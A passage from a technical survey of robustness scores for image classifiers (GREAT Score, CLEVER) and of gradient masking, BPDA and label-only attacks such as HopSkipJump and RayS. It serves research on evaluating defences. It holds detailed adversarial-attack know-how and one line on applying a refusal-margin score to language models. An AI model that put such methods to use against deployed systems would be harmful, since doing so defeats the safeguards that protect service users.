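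A second theorem, on sampling error, does guarantee that the average over enough generated images is close to the generator's true average. For the 500 images in the experiments, the theorem bounds the error at about 0.8 with 95 percent confidence, on a scale that runs only to 1.25. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound of 0.08. GREAT Score therefore reliably measures the average confidence gap on generated images, but it does not certify a distance.

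The score may still be useful for ranking models. Li and colleagues compared it with RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation was 0.66. Calibration raised it to 0.90, but they chose the calibration setting that best matched CW attack distances on these same models, so the higher figure depends on running an attack. The correlation also varied from −0.50 to 0.90 across the four output functions they tried. When they ran AutoAttack on the generated images, the correlation was 0.37 before calibration and 0.69 after.

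For five models on ImageNet, the text reports a correlation of 0.8, which matches the value calculated from the scores in the table, but the table's caption gives 0.9. Five models is a small sample, and the benchmark measured ℓ∞ changes while GREAT Score concerns ℓ2.

GREAT Score's main attraction is speed. It was roughly 400 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack per image, and it works on remote services that return confidences. Li and colleagues tested six commercial services that classify faces by gender, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. They also ran a query-based attack on one service, whose accuracy under attack was 66 percent on faces with glasses and 89 percent on faces without. Comparisons within one service are easier to trust than comparisons between services, because each provider may scale its confidences differently. Li, Chen and Ho later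 applied the same idea to language models in *GRE Score*, using a margin in refusal scores.

### The estimators' reply

People who use estimates can accept Goodfellow's sentence and still ask what they should use instead. Cohen and colleagues, who favour guarantees, acknowledged in 2019 that exact verification had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that made them less expressive. They added that no method for certifying a neural network directly had proved feasible on one large enough for ImageNet.

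A valid bound can also have little use. For the 50-layer network whose layer constants multiply to 640 million, a margin of 20 gives a certified distance of about 0.00000003. Nobody could use that figure to choose between two models, because it mostly reflects how loose the calculation is. An estimate that is usually within a factor of two of the true distance would be more informative, even though it is sometimes too high.

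The newer certificates only partly address this reply. Smoothing works at ImageNet scale, and *LipNeXt* reaches a billion parameters, but smoothing certifies a smoothed version of the classifier, not the original, and Lipschitz-based designs require a network built for certification. A developer who is still choosing a model can take either route and accept lower accuracy or more computation, but an auditor who receives a large, undefended network usually cannot. That auditor needs to know how often CLEVER's estimate is too high, and by how much.

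## Whether sampled gradients reveal how fast a classifier can change

CLEVER's score is too high when its samples miss the places where the margin changes fastest. Goodfellow showed in 2018 that adding one simple step to a network can cause this almost every time. CLEVER's developers replied that an evaluator who can see the step can work around it. Later comparisons with exact values suggest that sampling also substantially underestimates how fast the margin can change in ordinary networks. But on the two small networks where researchers could calculate the exact minimum distance, the average score was still well below it, because the bound behind CLEVER is conservative enough to offset the error.

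### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow takes an ordinary, undefended network g and puts a rounding step h in front of it, so the classifier becomes f(x) = g(h(x)). His example of such a step is

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

which rounds each pixel up to the next of c levels. With c = 255 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an image stored in the usual 8 bits passes through unchanged, because its pixels already lie on these levels. Any other input moves by less than 1/255 per pixel. The decisions therefore stay almost the same, and so does the network's vulnerability.

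The staircase function h, however, is constant between jumps, so the gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on one. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, and dividing the margin by it gives infinity. In the linear example, the minimum distance is 4, and the staircase changes it by less than 0.01. But CLEVER with a radius of 5 returns its cap of 5, and an implementation without the cap would report infinite robustness.

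This is gradient masking, where the gradients are uninformative although small changes to the input still alter the decision. Researchers already knew that it could defeat gradient-based attacks and so make a fragile network look robust. Goodfellow argues that it can mislead CLEVER too, even though CLEVER runs no attack.

CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which the staircase lacks because it has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that fills a fraction δ of the step. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, and as δ shrinks, the chance that any sample lands on a ramp approaches zero.

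### How narrow the ramps must be

Goodfellow does not work out how small δ must be in practice. He draws ramps a fifth as wide as a step and gives the probability of a zero derivative as 1 − δ. This is correct for a single coordinate, but an image has hundreds, and one pixel on a ramp is enough to produce a nonzero gradient. The following calculation is not in his note.

If N samples have d pixels each, and every pixel lands at a random position within its step, all of them miss the ramps with probability

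(1 − δ)^(dN)

For MNIST, d is 784 and CLEVER's usual N is 512,000, so the exponent is about 401 million. The samples have a 37 percent chance of missing every ramp if δ is 2.5 billionths, and a 95 percent chance if δ is about 0.13 billionths. With the ramps in Goodfellow's drawing, a typical sample would have about 157 pixels on a ramp.

Ramps that the samples do hit have the opposite effect. A ramp climbs a whole step in a fraction δ of the step's width, so it multiplies the gradient for that pixel by 1/δ. If all pixels matter equally and the ramps fill a fifth of each step, then at a typical sample a fifth of the pixels have gradients five times as large as before, and the rest have none. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the score falls to less than half. If δ is one millionth, the samples hit about 400 ramps, and each hit makes the norm at that sample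 about 36,000 times as large as before. If the estimate reflects those hits, the score falls almost to zero. A developer who hid the gradients this way would make the network look fragile unless the ramps were extremely narrow.

Ramps that take up 2.5 billionths of a step are about 10⁻¹¹ wide, while standard 32-bit numbers between 0.25 and 1 are at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. On a computer, most ramps therefore fall between two neighbouring numbers, and the function jumps again. The ramps answer the theoretical objection, but in practice the danger comes from the plain staircase, or anything else that sets gradients to zero.

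Goodfellow also argues that this can happen by accident. A sigmoid unit maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and its curve flattens out when the input is large. At an input of 20, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, so the usual slope formula, output × (1 − output), gives zero. If many units saturate like this, the network can get a high CLEVER score without being robust.

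He adds that CLEVER has no mechanism for detecting such failures. The plain staircase failure is easy to notice by looking at the sampled norms, which are all zero. Partial failures are harder to notice. If half the units pass no gradient and the rest work normally, the norms look plausible but are too small.

### Working around the mask

In their reply, Weng and colleagues first point out that they compute CLEVER from the logits, the network's raw outputs before a final function converts them to probabilities. Saturation in that final function therefore doesn't affect the score. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it either, because this scales the margin and its gradient by the same factor. But using the logits doesn't help with sigmoid units that saturate in earlier layers.

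For rounding steps, they use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that other researchers had introduced to break defences of this kind. The classifier still rounds each sampled image before processing it. When backpropagation reaches the rounding step, however, BPDA treats the step as if it had returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable as long as h(x) is close to x. In the notation above, the approximation is

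∇f(x) ≈ ∇g(h(x))

so the evaluator uses the gradient of the undefended network at the rounded point. In the linear example, this gives the gradient (3, 4) at every sample and the correct score of 4.

Weng and colleagues tested the approach on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 validation images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. They used two input transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75 percent quality. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores and average CW distances for the same images.

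| | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| CW attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19 to 28 percent, whereas Goodfellow's argument predicts a huge rise if the evaluator does not correct for gradient masking. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not make the network intrinsically more robust, and that BPDA "safely" eliminates the concern.

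BPDA handles the staircase example, but the score then describes only the network behind the rounding step, and rounding can magnify a change before it reaches that network. With 3-bit colour, a pixel value at level 32 of 255 stays at 32, but one at level 31 drops to 0, so lowering a value from 32 to 31 changes the network's input by 32 levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker does this to 100 of them, the image changes by an ℓ2 distance of 0.04, but the network's input changes by 1.25. The average runner-up score was 0.102, so an image change well below the score could alter the decision. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and if they are spread evenly over the levels, about 4,100 of them can be changed this way. Even with an exact Lipschitz constant for the inner network, the BPDA score would therefore not be a lower bound for the full classifier, which includes the rounding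 step.

The method also needs a smooth network behind the transformation that masks the gradients. If the transformation changes the image substantially, h(x) is not close to x and the approximation is unjustified. A decision tree is piecewise constant throughout, so it has no smooth part.

### Masks that nobody designed

BPDA requires the evaluator to know which step hides the gradients. A rounding layer is easy to find in the code, but some networks seem to learn to mask their gradients during training. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a range of defences on CIFAR-10 for signs of this. One network had been trained on images altered by a single-step attack, which follows the gradient once. It correctly classified 71 percent of ordinary test images and 88.5 percent of images altered by the same attack, so the attack apparently made the task easier. Its accuracy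 was zero under an attack that takes many small steps. The network had learned to produce misleading gradients, and no single layer was responsible.

Two of the eleven published defences in the comparison showed similar signs. Adversarial Interpolation kept 76 percent accuracy under the single-step attack and Feature Scatter kept 71.5 percent, but AutoAttack reduced both to 39 percent. Adversarial Interpolation also kept 4 percent accuracy under a gradient-based attack with no limit on how much it could change each image. Without that limit, a working attack should always succeed, since it could turn every image into uniform grey.

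Gomes's checklist for masking relies on such comparisons. Its warning signs include a query-only attack doing better than a gradient-based one, larger permitted changes causing no extra errors, and a wide gap between single-step and stronger attacks. Checking for any of these requires running attacks, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a CLEVER score is trustworthy needs the same attacks that the score was supposed to replace.

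Masking doesn't always raise the score. In Gomes's plots, the loss of a masked network (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) rises sharply close to the image and then falls again. Gradients there are large but point in an unhelpful direction. If CLEVER sampled them, the Lipschitz estimate would rise and the score would probably fall. Weng and colleagues argue that their random samples will probably fall outside such a region. This is true, but mainly because the samples are so far from the image.

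### Where the samples fall

In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. The share of a d-dimensional ball of radius R that lies within distance rR of the centre is

r^d

For MNIST, where d is 784, half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.1 percent of the radius. With R = 5, the chance that a point lands within 4.5 of the image is about 10⁻³⁶, so none of CLEVER's 512,000 samples will. The average CW distance on the convolutional MNIST network is 1.5, so CLEVER samples no gradients between the image and the nearest boundary, the region that determines the minimum distance.

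The bound requires only the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, so sampling far from the image is consistent with the theory. But the estimate then comes from noisy images at distance 5, where a network may behave quite differently. If the margin is steeper near the image, the samples miss the steepness and the score is too high. If it is steeper far away, the score is needlessly low, as in the curved example.

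A smaller radius brings the samples closer to the image but also lowers the cap on the score. Keeping the largest score from several radii would favour overestimates, as would keeping the larger of the first- and second-order scores.

Sampling gradients still works much better than the older method of Wood and Zhang, which uses slopes between pairs of points. For the convolutional MNIST network with the least likely class as rival, Weng and colleagues found an average distance of 9.95 with slopes, against 1.26 with CLEVER and 2.38 with the CW attack. A slope between two random points measures only the part of the gradient that lies along the line between them. In 784 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length, so the slopes are far too small, which makes the estimated distance too large.

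### Problems with the extreme value fit

CLEVER relies on the fitted distribution to make up for steep places that the samples miss. Extreme value theory justifies this only under a condition that ReLU networks do not meet. In such a network, the gradient depends only on which units are switched on. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of U units and d inputs divides the input space into at most

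C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With two inputs and three units, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The gradient is constant within each region, so its norm can take only finitely many values. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks, which also have finitely many combinations of active units.

Now let v be the share of the ball where the gradient norm takes its largest value. The maximum of n samples equals that value with probability

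1 − (1 − v)^n

which approaches 1 as n grows. The distribution of the maximum therefore collapses to a single point, and no shifting or rescaling can turn it into a reverse Weibull curve. The theorem explicitly excludes such limits.

Suppose the largest gradient norm in the ball is 12 and the norm is at most 10 outside the steepest region. If that region fills 1 percent of the ball, nearly every batch of 1,024 points hits it and the largest sampled norm is already correct, so the fit adds nothing. If the region fills a billionth of the ball, the 512,000 samples have only a 0.05 percent chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the batch maxima approach 10 and the curve may fit them perfectly. The samples then give no sign of the higher norm, and the score is up to 20 percent too high.

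A real network has so many regions that the sampled norms look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve can describe them well. But the theorem doesn't justify extending that curve beyond the data. Smooth networks avoid the problem of finitely many norms, but they don't guarantee a reverse Weibull limit either, because a bounded quantity can have a Gumbel limit if values close to its maximum are rare enough.

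The goodness-of-fit test is also weaker evidence than it appears. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that the distribution was fixed in advance, but Weng and colleagues fitted its three parameters to the same 500 maxima they then tested. This brings the curve closer to the data than an independent one would be and makes the test too lenient, as their results show. At the 5 percent level, a properly calibrated test should reject about 25 of 500 images even if the distribution is exactly right. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, their test rejected none for any norm or rival class.

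### Scores above attack distances

Even in the original experiments, some CLEVER scores were higher than the distances that attacks found, so those scores cannot be lower bounds. Weng and colleagues compared average scores and attack distances in ℓ2 for 11 networks, with three rival classes each, and the score was higher in 5 of the 33 cases.

| Network | Rival class | Average CLEVER score | Average CW distance |
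|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

Bounded ReLU may be an example of the masking that Goodfellow described. A unit at its cap passes on no gradient, and strong random noise could push many units to their caps. The sampled gradients would then be smaller than those an attacker finds near the original image. Weng and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the high scores, poorer fit and dependence on sample size that they report for this network.

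The results for the two networks with one hidden layer may have another cause. On CIFAR-10, the average score barely depends on the rival class (0.620, 0.597 and 0.599), although the CW distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up. The runner-up is usually the easiest class to reach, so its score should be close to the untargeted score, which averages only 0.219 for the same network on a separate set of 100 images. The scores may therefore contain an error in the choice of rival class as well as any sampling error.

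Averages can also hide failures on individual images. For the three ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted how often the ℓ2 score exceeded the CW distance. On Inception-v3, this happened for 25 percent of images when the rival was the least likely class, 23 percent when it was a random class and 15 percent when it was the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it happened for at most 4 percent of images. They note that the differences on Inception-v3 were mostly small, but a user who treated those scores as safe distances would have been wrong for up to a quarter of the images.

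These percentages are minimums, because a score can be below the attack distance and still above the true minimum distance. In ℓ∞, no score on the ImageNet networks exceeded an attack distance. The average ℓ∞ scores were mostly a fifth or less of those distances, so an attack would have had to succeed at a much shorter distance to expose an error.

### Comparisons with exact values

Measuring the error properly requires exact values. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* provides some for two very small MNIST networks, one with two layers and one with three, both with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers used Reluplex, a verification program, to find the exact minimum distance in ℓ∞. On the three-layer network, this took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours per image, depending on the rival class. They also ran CLEVER, the CW attack and Fast-Lin, their own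 method for calculating a certified lower bound. The table shows averages over 100 images.

| Layers | Rival class | Fast-Lin (certified) | CLEVER | Exact | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 2 | Random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 3 | Random | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
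| 3 | Least likely | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

In all six cases, the average CLEVER score was between 53 and 57 percent of the average exact minimum distance, which was closer than the certified bound. The attack gave the best single estimate of the minimum distance on these networks, exceeding the exact average by only 4 to 19 percent.

Exact values were not available in ℓ2, but in four of the six ℓ2 comparisons a slower certified method gave a larger average distance than CLEVER. For randomly chosen rival classes on the two-layer network, the certified average was 0.918 and the CLEVER average was 0.843. Certification took 23 seconds per image on one processor core, which was practical in this case.

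This advantage disappears on larger networks. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, the average certified ℓ∞ bound for random rivals was 0.0009 and the average attack distance was 0.0187, about 21 times as large. CLEVER gave 0.0131, and we can't tell from the other two figures whether that is a good estimate of the minimum distance or far too high.

Comparing distances tests all of CLEVER at once, whereas Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, tested the Lipschitz estimate separately. Their method, LipMIP, describes the network and its backpropagation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit becomes a 0-or-1 variable, and a standard solver finds the combination with the largest gradient norm. They ran CLEVER with its usual 500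 batches of 1,024 points and, for comparison, took the largest gradient norm among 1,000 random points without fitting a distribution. The table gives the average error relative to the exact constant.

| Network and region | Norm for the change | Largest of 1,000 samples | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ | −42% | −37% |
| MNIST 1s and 7s, radius 0.1 | ℓ1 | −44% | −38% |
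| MNIST 1s and 7s, radius 0.2 | ℓ1 | −35% | −27% |
| Synthetic data, 10 inputs, unit cube | ℓ∞ | −33% | +28% |
| Random weights, 16 inputs, unit cube | ℓ1 | −30% | −13% |

(For synthetic data in ℓ1, the paper lists an error of 0 for CLEVER and 4 percent for the exact method. The running times suggest that the two entries were swapped, in which case CLEVER's estimate was 4 percent too high.)

On the MNIST networks, CLEVER needed 512 times as many gradients as the simple method, plus the extreme value fit, to reduce the error by only 5 to 8 percentage points. With 10 or 16 inputs, the improvement was larger, but the estimate was too high on the synthetic data. We would expect this if the steepest regions are easy to hit in a few dimensions but hard to hit in 784. The networks were tiny, with 60 hidden units in the MNIST case, and these experiments don't show how the error changes for an ImageNet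 network. However, Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of the estimation methods grew during training on one synthetic dataset.

A Lipschitz constant that is 37 percent too low makes the margin divided by it 59 percent too high. Yet in the Reluplex comparison, the scores were only a little over half the exact distance. The networks and regions differ, so the figures cannot be combined directly, but the two results are compatible because CLEVER has two errors in opposite directions. Sampling underestimates the constant, which raises the score, while using the worst-case slope in the bound lowers it, as in the curved example. If the exact constant would give a score of 35 percent of the minimum distance, for instance, an estimate that is 37 percent too low would raise the score to 56 percent.

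The score is therefore safe only when the slack in the bound exceeds the sampling error. This may be common, but the method doesn't ensure it. The risk is greatest for a network whose margin falls steeply along a narrow path to the boundary and is fairly flat elsewhere, because random samples almost never land on that path and the bound has little slack along it.

Newer exact methods cover more cases but are still limited to small networks or inputs. *LipBaB* (2021) computes exact local constants in any of the standard norms, including ℓ2. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an algorithm that can compute the constant to any desired accuracy for almost every ReLU network. The algorithm repeatedly halves boxes along every dimension, so a single split in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is practical for a handful of inputs but impossible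 for 784.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use CLEVER, sometimes in ways that make its errors worse. Zhang and colleagues use it as a comparison measure for four image networks, including DenseNet-121 and a Transformer. To find the largest gradient norm, they sample 100 points per image at a radius of 0.1, whereas the original setting uses 512,000. With so few samples, the Lipschitz estimate is likely to be even lower and the score higher, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2018. *RDI* (2025), which proposes another robustness measure, lists CLEVER among methods that give provable lower bounds, although the Inception-v3 results rule this out.

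*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) illustrates how much a better estimator can matter. Its method flags altered inputs, and its guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the rate at which the classifier's output changes between two inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, the reported certification rate was 76.4 percent with the baseline estimator, which took 22 milliseconds per sample. A stronger estimator achieved most of the improvement in 108 milliseconds, reaching 91.6 percent, and reached 95.4 percent in 563 milliseconds.

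Provable upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant avoid the sampling problem, and they are becoming less conservative. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calculates such bounds at radii from 1/2 down to 1/256. Its average certified safe distance was 6.14 times that from the trivial bound, which suggests that part of the old gap between certificates and estimates came from calculating the bounds crudely.

Another response is to stop treating the score as a safe distance and use it as a predictor. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the second-order version of CLEVER to attacks that hide people from detection systems. Its score, Quad-CLEVER, predicts the relative amount of computation that different attacks will need, and the paper states that it is not a certified radius. An estimate that is consistently 40 percent too high would be dangerous as a safety limit,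 but it could still be used to compare attacks because their ranking would stay the same.

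## How much is lost when only queries are allowed

Without gradients, computing CLEVER directly takes billions of queries per image if the model returns scores, and is impossible if it returns only labels. Counterfactual search loses much less. On ordinary neural networks, a label-only search can come close to a gradient-based one after several thousand queries per image, and it can do better on networks that mask their gradients. It does badly on large ensembles of decision trees. In one comparison, two standard label-only searches stopped at 8 and 14 times the exact minimum distance.

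### Computing CLEVER from scores or labels

An evaluator who sees scores can approximate a gradient by central differences, which means raising each coordinate slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and dividing the change in the margin by the distance between the two points. Each coordinate takes two queries, so one gradient for an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates takes 301,056 queries. Gradients at CLEVER's original 512,000 sample points would take about 154 billion. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gave the limit on Google's image-recognition service as 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, one ImageNet image would take 163 years and one MNIST digit about ten months.

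Each query returns scores for every class, so the same queries cover all the rival classes. Probabilities work as well as logits, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Rounding is a bigger problem, because if the service rounds its scores to a few decimal places, a small step may not change them. The estimated gradient is then zero, as with gradient masking.

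An evaluator who sees only labels cannot calculate the CLEVER score directly, because it requires dividing the margin by its steepest slope near the input. The labels cannot determine the score indirectly either, because two classifiers can agree on every input and still have different CLEVER scores. For example, if the margin is 1 − x, the input is x = 0 and the radius is 1, the slope has size 1 everywhere and the score is 1. Replacing the margin with its cube, (1 − x)³, preserves its sign and therefore every decision, but the steepest slope in the interval becomes 12 and the score becomes 1/12.

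### Slopes in random directions

Wood and Zhang's slopes between pairs of points take only two queries each, however many coordinates the input has. But the slopes are usually far too small, which makes the estimated distance too large. Weng and colleagues tested the method on eight small networks, with three rival classes each. In all 24 ℓ2 comparisons, the average distance estimated from slopes was 2.3 to 22 times the average CW distance.

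More samples don't solve the problem when the input has many coordinates. In the two-dimensional linear example, where the gradient's norm is 5, about a third of random lines lie within 30 degrees of the gradient and give slopes above 4.3. With 784 coordinates and the same norm, the steepest of 512,000 random lines would typically have a slope of only about 0.9, which would make the estimated distance nearly six times too large.

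For ℓ2 distances, an evaluator could correct for this. The squared slope in a random direction equals, on average, the squared gradient norm divided by the number of coordinates, so multiplying the average squared slope by the number of coordinates estimates the squared norm. With 100 directions, this takes 200 queries per sample point instead of 301,056, and the typical error in the norm is about 7 percent. But CLEVER keeps the largest norm in each batch of 1,024, which tends to be one that was overestimated. If all the true norms were equal, the batch maximum would be more than 20 percent too high, and the score correspondingly too low. The full procedure would still take about 100 million queries per image.

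Zhang and colleagues propose a query-only version of their own measure, which uses the Fisher information matrix F. For a small change δ, the model's output probabilities shift by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gap between two probability distributions. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of F, which gives the shift in the most sensitive direction. A higher value means a less robust model. Without gradients, they estimate it as follows:

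1. Choose a random direction u and a small step h, such as 0.001.
2. Query the model at x + hu and x − hu.
3. For each class, divide the difference between the two log-probabilities by 2h and square the result.
4. Average these squares, weighted by the class probabilities at x.
5. Repeat for other directions and keep the largest average.

With queries alone, the estimated sensitivity of a ResNet-18 network on chest X-rays was 0.0056, compared with 5.95 when gradients were used. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 0.0032 instead of 0.73. The paper describes the gap as an order of magnitude, but the query-only estimates are too low by factors of about 1,060 and 230, so the models look far less sensitive than they are.

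The cause is the same as for the slopes. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that the chance of a random direction lining up with the most sensitive one falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their simulation with 10,000 dimensions and 10 classes, sampling 1,000 random directions in the input space underestimated the true value by 99.8 percent. Using the gradients to reduce the problem to 10 dimensions lowered the error to 13.9 percent, but this reduction is impossible with queries alone.

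They still recommend the query-only version for auditing proprietary models, because it ranked the two datasets in the same order as the white-box version did. With only two datasets, the orders would match by chance half the time. The query-only estimate also reduced the ratio between the two datasets' scores from about 8 to less than 2.

### Following the boundary with labels

Label-only search looks for the decision boundary directly, without using the margin. It starts with any input that gets a different decision, then bisects the line between that input and the original. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the segment known to contain a crossing. In the linear example, the original input is (3, 4), and (3, −2) is a counterfactual at distance 6. After ten queries, bisection has located the crossing at (3, −1) to within 0.006. That point is at distance 5, but the minimum is 4, so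 the search must now find a better direction.

The Boundary Attack, the label-only method that Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by trial and error. It proposes random steps that bring the counterfactual closer to the original input, and keeps a step only if the decision remains different. Chen and colleagues observe that it wastes the information in rejected steps. Their method, HopSkipJump, uses both outcomes:

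1. Use bisection to reach the boundary.
2. Take many tiny random steps from that point and record +1 for each one that lands on the counterfactual side and −1 for each one that does not.
3. Multiply each step by its +1 or −1 and average the results. This average estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary.
4. Move in that direction, away from the boundary, and halve the move if necessary until the decision is still different.
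5. Return to step 1.

If the estimated direction is exact in the linear example, the first move from (3, −1) has length 5 and leads to (0, −5). Bisection between that point and the original reaches the boundary at (1.67, 0), which is 4.22 from the original. One more round reduces the distance to 4.07.

The estimated direction is much less accurate when inputs have many dimensions. HopSkipJump begins with 100 random steps per round. With that many steps and a locally flat boundary, the cosine between the estimated and correct directions is about 0.27 for an MNIST digit and 0.02 for an ImageNet image, where 1 would be perfect. The search still makes progress because even a poor direction helps slightly and the method runs many rounds, with more steps in later ones.

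Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and some smoothness conditions, the moves converge to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum. They also prove that the label-based estimate has the correct direction on average as the random steps shrink towards zero. Neither result guarantees that the moves will reach the nearest counterfactual.

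### Distance depends on the query budget

Chen and colleagues measured how the distance falls as the number of queries rises, using 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. The table gives median ℓ2 distances when any other class counts as a counterfactual.

| Network | Search | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
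| MNIST, convolutional | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The query budget can reverse a comparison between two models. After 1,000 HopSkipJump queries, the ImageNet network's counterfactuals are about four times as far away as the MNIST network's, but after 20,000 queries they are closer than the MNIST network's. The ImageNet distance was still falling after 25,000 queries. A counterfactual distance therefore means little without the number of queries used to find it, and two models with different input sizes may need different budgets for a fair comparison.

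The gap between label-only and gradient-based search depends on the task. When each search had to reach a particular wrong class on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the CW attack's average distance of 0.33. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump matched the CW distance of 0.96 after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but HopSkipJump could choose any wrong class, while the CW attack had to reach a particular one. When HopSkipJump also had to reach a particular class, its median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, about 11 times the CW figure. These comparisons are rough, since they set medians against averages.

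### When labels work better than gradients

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) simplifies the search for ℓ∞ distances. Once one pixel has changed by a given amount, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase this distance, so RayS considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all pixels moving up, then reverses ever smaller blocks of them and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Before using bisection along a new direction, it tests the point at the best distance so far. If the classifier's decision is unchanged there, RayS rejects the direction after that single query. With enough queries, it reaches a direction that no single reversal can improve, but this is again only a local minimum.

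Chen and Gu average the distances over all test images and call the result the average decision boundary distance. It is essentially a CERScore with an ℓ∞ distance and a different search. They calculated it for five CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of defensive training, using 1,000 images and up to 40,000 queries per image. The last two columns show accuracy under RayS and under the most successful of four gradient-based attacks, when no pixel may change by more than 0.031.

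| Defensive training | Distance, HopSkipJump | Distance, RayS | Accuracy, RayS | Accuracy, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.064 | 0.040 | 57.3% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.060 | 0.038 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.049 | 0.031 | 46.9% | 68.9% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.048 | 0.030 | 44.5% | 54.8% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 0.044 | 0.029 | 42.5% | 57.9% |

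On the first two networks, the gradient-based attacks did only 2 to 3 percentage points better than RayS. On the other three, RayS reduced accuracy by 10 to 22 points more than they did. Adversarial Interpolation looks like the best defence by the gradient-based results, but its boundary, as measured by RayS, was closer to the inputs than those of the first two networks. Gomes later found signs of gradient masking in two of the other three, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

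Chen and Gu suggest that gradient-based attacks fail here because they optimize a proxy, such as a low probability for the correct class, rather than the real goal. Two altered images can have the same probability for the correct class, while only one of them has another class that is almost as probable. A label-only search avoids this problem because it compares actual distances to the boundary.

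HopSkipJump's distances were 52 to 60 percent larger than RayS's, yet both searches ranked the five networks in the same order. An inefficient search can therefore still rank models correctly if its error is similar on all of them. But a third label-only method, SignOPT, found distances of 0.169 to 0.202 and ranked the networks in a different order.

The implementation also seems to matter. Chen and Gu report that, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, HopSkipJump found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 for only 19.9 percent of images in 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump's developers had reported a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same architecture, so at least half of their images were well within 0.05. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the searches used different code or settings.

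### Newer label-only searches

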